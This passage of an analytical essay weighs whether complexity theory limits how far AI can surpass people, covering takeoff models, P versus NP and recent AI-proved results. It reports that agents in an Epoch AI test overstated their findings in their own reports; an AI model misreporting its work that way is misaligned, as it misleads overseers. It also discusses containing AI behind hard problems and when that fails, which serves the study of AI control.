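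Reliability still falls as tasks get longer. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. If an agent had a constant chance of failing in each hour of work, an 80% horizon of one hour would imply a 50% horizon of about three hours, so reliability falls more slowly than compounding errors would suggest. Either agents repair many of their mistakes, or success depends more on the kind of task than on its length.

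Later models have solved harder tasks. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

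By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. Computers can check code and proofs automatically, as Lean did for Fermat's Last Theorem, which helps models both in training and while they work.

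Models do less well on work without such a check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the research group expects of its employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A limit on operations per token can't explain these failures, since designing a good test takes very little arithmetic.

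## If hard problems stay hard, can a machine still far outperform people?

NP-hard problems stay hard even for an agent that can run programs, and several writers argue that this limits how far machines can surpass people. Most of them accept that machines will one day match human intelligence, and use complexity theory to argue about what happens after that.

### The ceiling in its proponents' words

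In his 2014 blog post *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam argued against a "hard takeoff", in which a machine slightly smarter than people designs a smarter one, which designs a still smarter one in less time, and so on. He objected that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". To model a molecule exactly, for example, a chemist must solve an equation that is intractable for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods, which are the least accurate, take a number of steps that grows as the square of the molecule's size. Naam accepted that people can build digital minds, but he suspected that designing intelligence is a problem of this kind or worse.

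In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh wrote that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity". Suppose a problem takes n! steps (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) and computing power doubles every year. Going from n = 20 to n = 21 then takes more than four years, and going from 100 to 101 takes almost seven. Walsh acknowledged that heuristics often get round worst-case hardness, but thought that even a superhuman intelligence would be unable to find approximate answers to some problems. He nevertheless expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that its intelligence would then grow exponentially.

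In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, Nathan Myhrvold expected there to still be work for people because some problems will always be hard for computers. In the 1960s NASA employed people to do calculations by hand. Electronic computers took over the arithmetic, yet NASA now employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it ever did human calculators. He attributes this growth to faster machines, which bring new problems within reach but only with human help.

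This conclusion depends on people being better than machines at finding ways to tackle hard problems. That was true when Myhrvold wrote, but agents have since rewritten satisfiability solvers to beat the human-made champions, and OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming resolved a question that people had worked on for decades. Myhrvold himself said at a 2025 event, according to GeekWire, that AI would catch up with people after at least one more "miracle", the ability to create a new abstract concept and reason about it.

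The most recent version comes from Keith Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), he argues against people who want to halt AI development because a superintelligence might destroy humanity. He objects that "intelligence" has no technical definition, so nobody can prove anything about what a superintelligence could do. Hardness does have a technical definition, he argues, and a hard problem stays hard for every solver, however clever. Adams wants engineers to use hard problems to contain AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages. Even without such barriers, he expects AIs to be "boxed in one way or another just as we find ourselves".

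The last five words of that quotation weaken the argument, because limits that apply to both people and machines may still leave room for machines to get far ahead.

### From hard problems to small consequences

None of these writers spells out every step between the hardness of a problem and the power of a machine. Gwern Branwen did so in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

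1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to do are NP-hard or worse.
2. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small consequences in the long run.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore make little difference, and so will all AIs together.

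Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the first five questionable or false.

### Are the tasks that matter hard?

One of Adams's examples of a hard problem is packing a bag. Each item has a weight and a value, the bag has a weight limit, and the aim is to carry the greatest value. With 100 items there are 2^100 possible selections, about 10^30, and the problem is NP-hard. But if the limit is 10 kilograms and every item weighs a whole number of grams, a program can find the best selection with about a million comparisons. It works out the best value for every weight up to the limit using only the first item, then using the first two, and so on. For each weight, it compares the best value without the new item to the new item's value plus the best value already found for the remaining weight. The method becomes impractical only when the weights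 have many digits. Even then, a program can get within 1% of the best value in polynomial time.

Many tasks allow some such escape, and Branwen lists several that have little to do with approximation. One is to specialise. Any program that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs provably needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the items are whole numbers below 1,000, a program can instead count how often each number occurs, which takes one pass through the list.

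Another way is to accept a tiny risk of error. Michael Rabin, who lectured in 1974 on the theoretical impediments to AI, later published a randomised test for prime numbers. Each round catches a non-prime at least three times in four, so the chance that a non-prime passes 20 rounds is below one in a trillion. Programmers still use the test, although a slower, error-free method now exists.

An engineer can also change the task. If a robot navigates a warehouse less well than a person, it can follow white lines or barcodes on the floor. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver.

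Complexity theorists can fairly object that many problems are hard in practice too, such as random satisfiability formulas. Working out the exact result of perfect play from an arbitrary position on a full-sized Go board may be beyond any computer that anyone could ever build. Some of these problems have no useful regularity to exploit, and it would be a mistake to assume that a superintelligence could get around every obstacle.

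Even with this objection, intractability need not stop machines from far outperforming people. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without computing the exact result of perfect play, because its judgement was better than his.

### A ceiling does not fix the gap

Hardness limits people too, so how far a machine can outperform them depends on how far below the limit they are, which complexity theory does not measure. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Scott Aaronson's argument that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems in general, because they would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" in the course of evolution.

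People are already at the limit on some tasks. An adult can play perfect noughts and crosses, so no machine can do better. Programs have reached the limit in checkers, where a team proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

Chess masters play far from perfectly. An analysis cited by Branwen found that top grandmasters, except at their very best, choose the move that the chess program Rybka recommends no more than about 55% of the time. Rybka's successors are much stronger, so it was not playing perfectly either. In Go, professionals lose about 1.2 percentage points of winning probability with each move, according to a 2021 study that Branwen also cites. Over the 75 or so moves a player makes in a game, that adds up to 90 points, and a player starts with only about 50. Professionals still win because their human opponents make mistakes at a similar rate.

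Such small mistakes add up to large differences in ratings. In 2016 Branwen compared the program Komodo, rated 3,358, with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882. The standard formula gave Komodo an expected score of 94 points in 100 games. By 2025 Stockfish's lead over Carlsen had grown to more than 750 points, which gives him an expected score of about one point in 100 games. Neither program plays perfect chess, and the hardness of chess on boards of unlimited size has not narrowed the gap.

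A computer's speed can also let it outperform people on problems that take exponential time for both. Suppose a person and a computer each have an hour to settle a satisfiability formula by trying every assignment. A person who checks one assignment a second can cover 11 variables, and a computer that checks a billion a second can cover 41. With Monien and Speckenmeyer's 1985 method for 3-SAT, the computer can cover 60. An advantage of 30 or 50 variables is "slight" for a machine a billion times faster. But a scheduling puzzle with 40 yes-or-no choices is an ordinary size, and the computer can solve it within the hour by trying every assignment, while the person can't.

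*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further than Branwen and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. A commenter suggested that the combinatorial explosion might still be a soft limit, since intelligence would eventually have to try one answer after another, as evolution does. The author replied that engines and computer chips also have too many possible designs to search blindly, yet people design them, and evolution never did in billions of years. Trial and error does become necessary at some point, but the reply shows that a better designer can get much further before reaching it.

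### Small leads and large consequences

Branwen's main objection to the fourth and fifth steps of the argument is that small differences in performance often have large effects, especially in competition. A racehorse can win the prize by a fraction of a second. A logistics company that cuts the last 1–2% of waste from its routes can gain a lot, because its profit margin is only a few per cent.

Advantages also accumulate. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has 59% more money after 50 years. Ignoring draws, a chess player who scores 94% in single games wins about 99.8% of five-game matches. A player who scores 99% loses one match in 100,000.

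Brains offer a comparison that doesn't depend on contests. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat has about 760 million, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less ability than the one before, but the total was enough for people to take over most of the planet.

Sceptics of rapid AI progress point to the same pattern in computers. A *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in performance in areas including chess and Go. But chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds by ten. If a program gains 100 points each time its hardware doubles, each doubling multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8. Walsh makes the general point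 that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it.

The critics' premise is true for some tasks. For example, the best known tour of 1.9 million places around the world is so close to the shortest possible that a superintelligence could shorten it by less than 0.05%. But existing programs found that tour, and no person could have found it by hand.

The last step of the argument, from one AI to all of them, also leaves out the fact that programs can be copied. It takes more than 15 years to train a world-champion Go player, and most who try fail, but anyone with the right computer can copy AlphaZero. A program no more able than one good researcher would matter a great deal if a company could run 100,000 copies of it, whatever the complexity class of their work.

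### How self-improvement adds up

Naam's strongest argument concerns research on AI itself. He assumes that the work needed to design a mind grows as the square of its ability. A team with ability 1 builds an AI with ability 2, which then designs a successor with the same resources and in the same time. The AI can do twice as much work as the team, but twice the work yields only √2 times the ability, so the successor is 1.41 times as able as the AI. The successor can do only 1.41 times as much work as its predecessor, so the next gain is 1.19 times, then 1.09. Ability levels off at 4, because a system with ability 4 can design only its equal.

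In the first version of his post, Naam divided by √2 instead of multiplying, so he concluded that an AI could design a new one "only 70% as intelligent as itself". *Complexity no Bar to AI* pointed out that this makes no sense, since an AI could copy itself. Naam's corrected version puts the ceiling at a doubling.

The ceiling depends on resources staying fixed. If the AIs and the companies that run them have ten times as many computers in each round as in the one before, the formula becomes

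new ability = 2 × √(designer's ability × resources),

and the results look very different.

| Round | Ability with fixed resources | Gain | Ability with resources growing tenfold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | | 2 | |
| 1 | 2.83 | × 1.41 | 8.94 | × 4.47 |
| 2 | 3.36 | × 1.19 | 59.8 | × 6.69 |
| 3 | 3.67 | × 1.09 | 489 | × 8.18 |
| 4 | 3.83 | × 1.04 | 4,420 | × 9.04 |
| 5 | 3.91 | × 1.02 | 42,100 | × 9.51 |

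The gain in the right-hand column approaches 10. Once the designer's ability and resources are each ten times what they were a round earlier, it can do 100 times as much work, and the square root of 100 is 10.

Resources can't grow tenfold each round for long. By the fifth round, the project would use 100,000 times what the first AI did. If the first AI cost a billion dollars, the fifth successor would cost 100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output, unless computing had become cheaper. So the right-hand column could apply for a few rounds, and the left-hand column once resources stop growing.

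Even with fixed resources, Naam's ceiling comes from giving every round the same amount of time. If systems can work for longer, progress slows but does not end. A system must do four times the work that went into its own design to double its ability, and since each system is twice as able as the last, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

The result also depends heavily on how difficulty is assumed to grow. With fixed resources, if the work grows as the cube of ability, the total gain is only 1.41 times. If it grows as the power 1.1, the total gain is 1,024 times, and if it grows in proportion to ability, each round doubles ability forever. These figures fit Naam's conclusion that there is no takeoff unless difficulty grows linearly or very close to it. In his worst case, where difficulty grows exponentially, even tenfold growth in resources adds only a roughly constant amount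 of ability per round.

Nobody knows which of these assumptions is right. Complexity theory can't settle the question, because it classifies precisely stated problems, and "design a more capable AI" is not one. Naam offered chemistry as an analogy, but the square law in his example describes the running time of certain simulation methods, not how much harder research becomes.

He also gave historical evidence. Companies are already more capable than any individual, he wrote, and "not one has achieved transcendence". Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which helped to design the next ones, yet the doubling time for performance stayed roughly constant. This is a good argument against an explosion within hours. But a constant doubling time is exponential growth, and Intel could sustain it because resources kept growing.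 Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry therefore resembles the right-hand column more than the left.

### Could improvements speed up?

A machine might speed up its own improvement without more hardware by making the software that does research more efficient. *the ai explosion might never happen*, a LessWrong post, describes a threshold. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, each doubling takes longer and progress fizzles. Under Naam's square law, doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by only 1.41, which is below the threshold. Even above the threshold, the acceleration would not last forever, because returns to software research would eventually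 worsen.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how long each round of the loop takes. If the first round takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the rounds last 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into two years. But if training a new system always takes at least a month, every round from the fifth onward takes a month, and growth no longer becomes infinite. Ord finds that reaching infinite growth by a definite date is harder than recent economic models suggest. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if a system improves by a factor of 2 in its first month, 4 in its second, 8 in its third and so on, its ability is finite at every date.

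Walsh had already argued that gains might shrink. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, a system may improve forever without doubling its intelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking gains need not have a finite total. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually exceeds any number. He is right, but the series grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, so it gives little support to anyone expecting an explosion.

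Yampolskiy's reply on complexity is better. He accepts that no program can solve undecidable problems in general, but argues that a machine can be superintelligent without solving them, because there are solvable problems at every level of difficulty. His further suggestion that quantum computers or machines not yet invented might avoid the complexity limits is much weaker, since no known quantum algorithm solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

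Walsh thought his best argument was that doing a task well differs from improving one's ability to do it. He wrote that better speech recognition had not improved the deep learning behind it, and that people had worked hard for every advance in deep learning. Yampolskiy answered that a machine superior to people in every field would also be superior at AI research. This is true by definition, but it leaves open how good a machine is at AI research before it reaches that point, which researchers were able to test by 2026.

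### What agents can do in AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks the company's researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) breaks the results down by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users $23,000.

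In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI describe a different test, in which agents had to find a new idea. The agents were asked to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. The agents overstated their findings in their own reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the published method and still fell short of it.

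*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a report on two case studies, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Its researchers gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. According to the report, many benchmarks had shown agents making progress where success is easy to verify, but most research isn't like that. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

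The sample of two is small, and the Epoch test covers only one invention. Still, the pattern matches OpenAI's figures, in which agents are much better at some parts of research than at others, and the weak parts limit overall progress. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only 1.85 times as fast, because the remaining 54% would take just as long. The real effect could be smaller, since the 46% is a success rate on tasks of one length and someone has to find the failures. If agents did 90% of the work, research could go at most ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times.

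## Does the P versus NP question matter for superintelligence?

Arguments for a limit on machine intelligence usually assume that NP-hard problems have no fast exact algorithm, which nobody has proved. If P equals NP, a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, and these arguments lose most of their support. If P differs from NP, NP-hard problems stay hard in the worst case, but a machine may still do very well on the instances it needs to solve.

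### Gödel's question to von Neumann

In March 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a machine that decides whether a formula has a proof of length n, and asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n. If it grew only like n or n², he wrote, the machine could take over all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. The mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further. Theorists later recognised the letter, written 15 years before Stephen Cook's 1971 paper, as an early statement of the P versus NP problem.

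Gödel's machine is possible if P equals NP, because computers can check formal proofs quickly, as Lean does. Whether a statement has a proof of at most n bits is therefore an NP problem. A program that could solve such problems quickly could use the answers to find the proof one bit at a time. It would test whether some valid proof starts with 0, write 0 if so and 1 if not, then keep that bit and test the next one. A one-megabyte proof would take eight million tests.

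Whether this is useful depends on the exponent. Suppose a computer performs 10^18 steps a second. If each question about an n-bit proof takes n² steps, the computer finds the one-megabyte proof in under nine minutes. If each question takes n³ steps, it needs 130 years, and at n⁴ steps, a billion years.

When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems in 2000, complexity theorists joked that a proof of P = NP would earn all seven million, because the winner could use it to solve the other six. Lance Fortnow retells the joke in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

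The same procedure would find designs, such as the lightest bridge that passes a given stress calculation. It would also make learning easy. Whether some program of at most k bits reproduces a million labelled examples within a set time is a question in NP, so a machine could find the shortest such program. This is similar to the idealised learner that Lattimore and Hutter studied, which always picks the simplest rule. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues that learning human-like behaviour is intractable would no longer hold, because it assumes that NP problems have no fast randomised algorithm.

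If a program could solve NP problems quickly, nearly all encryption would fail. The program could recover a 256-bit key by answering only 256 yes-or-no questions, each about whether some key that begins with certain bits turns a known message into its coded form.

Even so, P = NP wouldn't make every problem easy. EXPTIME is larger than P whether or not P = NP, so chess on boards of unlimited size would remain provably intractable. A fast algorithm for NP would also help only where a computer can check the answers. If the only way to find out whether a drug is safe is to give it to people, the algorithm can't replace the trial.

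Fortnow would like P to equal NP, with an efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems. He writes in Computational Complexity that it would speed up the search for cures "without the angst of LLMs that might rise up against us". His co-blogger Bill Gasarch doubts that civilisation would get safely through the period when codes stopped working. But Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, also list the design and training of AI systems among the things a practical algorithm could transform. Anyone who had one could use it to build the machines that worry Fortnow, and probably better ones.

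### A proof that changes nothing

A proof that P equals NP might have no practical effect. Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook, described a universal search program in 1973. It runs every possible program at once, gives shorter ones more time, and checks their outputs. If a 1,000-bit program can quickly find assignments that satisfy a formula, Levin's program will also find them, but it will take about 2^1000 times as long. So if P equals NP, we already have a polynomial-time method for finding these assignments, but it is far too slow to use. Nicky Mouha, formerly a cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would then be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

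The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 was a smaller result of this kind, changing the theory but not the solvers. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof of the same result in 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" in exploring definitions and approaches. The simpler proof doesn't make the algorithm faster, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity that no version of the algorithm will ever beat clause learning.

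### Impagliazzo's five worlds

A proof that P differs from NP would show that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of any NP-hard problem, but the hard instances might still be so rare that nobody encounters one.

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds. He illustrated them with the schoolteacher whom the young Gauss embarrassed by instantly adding the numbers from 1 to 100. To get revenge, the teacher looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer the class can check.

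| World | What holds there | What the teacher can do | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something nearly as good | Nothing, because Gauss solves whatever the class can check | Fails |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Find a hard problem only with about as much work as Gauss needs to solve it | Fails |
| Pessiland | Typical instances are hard, but no one-way functions exist | Set hard problems, but without knowing the answers | Fails |
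| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Set hard problems and know the answers | Works between people who already share a secret |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Agree on the answers with the other pupils while Gauss listens | Works between strangers |

(A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse on typical inputs.)

P differs from NP in four of these worlds, but encryption still fails in two of those four. Keith Adams's proposal to contain AI behind hard problems, with the machine in the place of Gauss, works only if we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't show that we live in either.

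The teacher doesn't outthink Gauss in any of the worlds. In Minicrypt, he knows the answer because he picked it first and built the problem around it, much like a person choosing a password. If someone else had set the problem, the teacher would be as stuck as Gauss.

### Better heuristics than ours

Naam, Walsh and Adams all expect hard problems to limit machines. As Aaronson argues, the same limits would apply to brains, so a machine could surpass us with heuristics that are imperfect but better than ours. How far it could surpass us this way depends on how far human heuristics fall short of the best possible.

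A result in number theory suggests that, in mathematics at least, people fall well short of the limits set by computational complexity. In October an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical exceptions to the expected pattern of the prime numbers, and mathematicians had tried for decades to rule them out. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the proof took eight pages, and the Oxford mathematician Ben Green then shortened it to five. The Stanford number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman saw such proofs as a strong hint that P differs from NP, since this one was so easy to check and had been so hard to find.

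The model found a five-page argument that human experts had missed for decades. This is weak evidence for any answer to P versus NP, which concerns the fastest possible method. The experts' failure shows only that their own methods missed the argument. The model's success is better evidence for Aaronson's point about heuristics.

Fortnow has a different reason for thinking the theorem is unimportant. In a 2022 article for Communications of the ACM, he argued that the world was heading for a state he calls Optiland, where people get most of the benefits of P = NP and keep their cryptography. Solvers handle the satisfiability problems that industry cares about, and machine learning finds patterns that nobody could write down. This is compatible with Cryptomania because cryptographers deliberately choose hard instances, which most other people don't do.

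In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning still struggled to add long lists of numbers, and that his dream of an AI system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs seemed a long way off. In November 2026 he admitted in Computational Complexity that he had failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves within five years. He now asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means.

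The question is not entirely rhetorical, because solvers still fail on random formulas with a few hundred variables, and Fortnow expects a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems to speed up medicine. Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) makes a more careful claim, that people rarely run into a hard problem unless they look for one. Fortnow compares this to taking his daughter out in a snowstorm to teach her to handle a skid. When she braked hard in an empty car park, the anti-lock brakes stopped the car without a skid. People may also avoid asking questions they expect programs to fail on, which would make hard problems seem rarer than they are.

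### Why the old proof methods fail

Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026) that nobody had even a viable approach to P versus NP. A proof that they differ must rule out every fast algorithm for problems such as finding k mutual friends in a network, including algorithms that don't resemble a search. He gives the absurd example of an algorithm that computes certain numbers, called eigenvalues, from the table of who knows whom. It answers yes if two of them, at positions given by some pair of prime numbers, differ by more than 1/k. This method doesn't work, but a proof must exclude it and infinitely many others.

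Theorists have also proved that three families of argument can't succeed.

Diagonalisation is the oldest method for proving that some problems need more time than others. It lists all programs that run within some time limit and constructs a problem on which each of them gets at least one input wrong. Hartmanis and Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem this way. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer a box that instantly answers questions of some fixed kind. They described one box that makes P equal NP and another that makes them differ. An argument that holds whichever box is added, as ordinary diagonalisation does, therefore cannot settle whether P equals NP. Theorists call this barrier relativisation.

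Other researchers tried to prove that NP problems need large circuits. They typically looked for a property that most functions have, that a computer can test for fairly quickly, and that no function with a small circuit has. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich pointed out that such a test would distinguish truly random functions from the pseudorandom ones that small circuits can produce. Modern cryptography depends on nobody being able to do that. If the cryptography is secure, no "natural proof" of this type can succeed.

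The third barrier limits a trick from around 1990 that got past relativisation. The trick is to turn a Boolean formula into a polynomial, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x, and then evaluate the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that this trick and diagonalisation together can't settle P versus NP.

### Machines that prove problems hard

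Five months after Fortnow's post, AI systems proved two lower bounds that researchers had sought for decades. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant posed this algebraic analogue of P versus NP in the late 1970s. VP contains the polynomials that a modest number of additions and multiplications can compute, such as the determinant. VNP allows a sum over exponentially many such terms, and the permanent is one of its hardest members. If a grid has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

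Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's bound, which shows that computing the permanent of an n-by-n grid takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c. If c is 1, this equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). Because that exponent grows without limit, the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but the exponent grows very slowly. For a 1,000-by-1,000 grid the bound is about three million operations, roughly three for each entry, and it doesn't pass n³ until n exceeds 134 million. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, so the true number could lie anywhere between the two.

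Aaronson says both companies' proofs end in a diagonalisation, and he thinks this is how they avoid the natural-proofs barrier. A diagonal argument constructs one hard-to-compute function and doesn't need a property that most functions share. He suspects there is also an explanation for how the proofs get round an algebraic version of relativisation, but can't yet give it. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, which Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni developed to attack this problem and eventually P versus NP.

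The result doesn't carry over to P versus NP because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, such as inspect the individual bits of a number. Computational Complexity explains that VP ≠ VNP doesn't even imply the corresponding statement about circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates, which itself wouldn't show that NP problems need large circuits.

Random inputs can test whether an algebraic circuit always outputs zero much more reliably than whether a Boolean formula is always false. If the circuit computes a polynomial of degree 100 that is not identically zero, and each input is a random whole number from 1 to a million, the output is zero with probability at most 1 in 10,000. A Boolean formula in n variables may have only one satisfying assignment, which a random guess finds with probability 1 in 2^n.

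On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying grids of numbers, and the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n grids. OpenAI had found a method with an exponent of 2.25 in October, and the new proof shows that no method has a lower one. Ignoring constant factors, the exponent of 2.25 means about 10^9 operations for n = 10,000, compared with 10^12 for the schoolbook method and 10^8 just to read one grid. Many theorists had expected an exponent of 2. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not, but that he never thought proving any bound above 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

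Matrix multiplication is in P, so this result does not help settle P versus NP. The bound is about N^1.125, where N is the input size. Separating P from NP requires a bound for some NP problem that exceeds every fixed power of N, including N² and N^100.

A third result, from OpenAI's batch of 6 October, bears more directly on what heuristics can guarantee. It proves Subhash Khot's 2002 unique games conjecture, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists it among the highlights. Suppose an organiser wants to split guests between two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A fast algorithm from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Researchers had shown that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard if the conjecture was true. So if P differs from NP, no machine will ever have a fast method with a better guarantee, although a machine may well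 do better on most actual guest lists.

These results count against the idea that machines must be weak because some problems are hard. The bound on the permanent applies to Claude, which proved it, as much as to any human mathematician. It did not make Claude worse at finding proofs, because finding that proof did not require computing large permanents. Very capable AI systems exist even though some problems are hard, and AI systems now supply much of the evidence for that hardness.

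Claude and competing models still fail at most open problems. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's models solved under 10% of the problems they attempted for the October batch, though human mathematicians had solved none of them.

### Forecasts and rumours

As of 5 December 2026, there is no accepted proof that P equals NP or that it doesn't. Two leading complexity theorists disagree about how soon one might come. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he expects none in his lifetime "by man or machine". He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the Moon.

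They agree that P probably differs from NP. Aaronson had put the probability at 97%. He lowered it to 95% after the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, which showed that theorists could be wrong about which problems are hard, and raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

Fortnow's argument from the infinite number of possible algorithms would also count against proofs that already exist. The proof that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop covers infinitely many programs, yet it is short, as a reader of his June post pointed out. Another reader answered that proofs about programs with unlimited time are much easier than proofs about programs with limited time. That is fair, but the bound on the permanent also applies to limited resources and covers infinitely many circuits.

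The lack of a known approach is a better reason for doubt, but reasons of this kind have held up poorly this year. In June Fortnow complained in Computational Complexity that he couldn't get an AI to write a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. By November Lean had checked Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson's optimism rests mostly on the pace of recent results, but P versus NP is much harder, and progress could stall there. Neither forecast deserves much confidence.

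In late November, rumours spread that AI companies were hiding results too dangerous to publish, including ways to break encryption. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, said he had specific information about one coming breakthrough in theoretical code-breaking, which posed no imminent danger. He had also heard endless rumours of worse, but nothing specific.

Three days later, Aaronson (2026) identified the breakthrough in *Now It Can Be Told* as an Anthropic quantum algorithm for attacking some newer forms of encryption, impractical even on a large quantum computer. He couldn't trace where the other rumours came from. On 2 December, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, had confirmed in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The bodies said the discoveries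 were not an "immediate and widespread threat".

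## Which limits would bind even a superhuman machine?

The encryption in which AI companies found weaknesses in 2026 had been believed, but not proven, to be hard to break. Other limits rest on proofs or the laws of physics, so new discoveries are unlikely to remove them. But even a permanent limit may matter little if people face it too or if there is a way around it.

### Problems that no program can solve, or solve quickly

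In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) give a short version of the argument in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. Suppose an AI system A examines programs and answers "well-behaved" to claim that a program always stops, but may also answer "don't know". Someone writes a program G that runs A on G itself. G then runs forever if A answers "well-behaved" and stops at once if A gives any other answer. So if A never makes a false claim, it can't call G well-behaved, and G therefore stops.

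Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no system can be both accurate and trusted and also solve every problem that people can provably solve.

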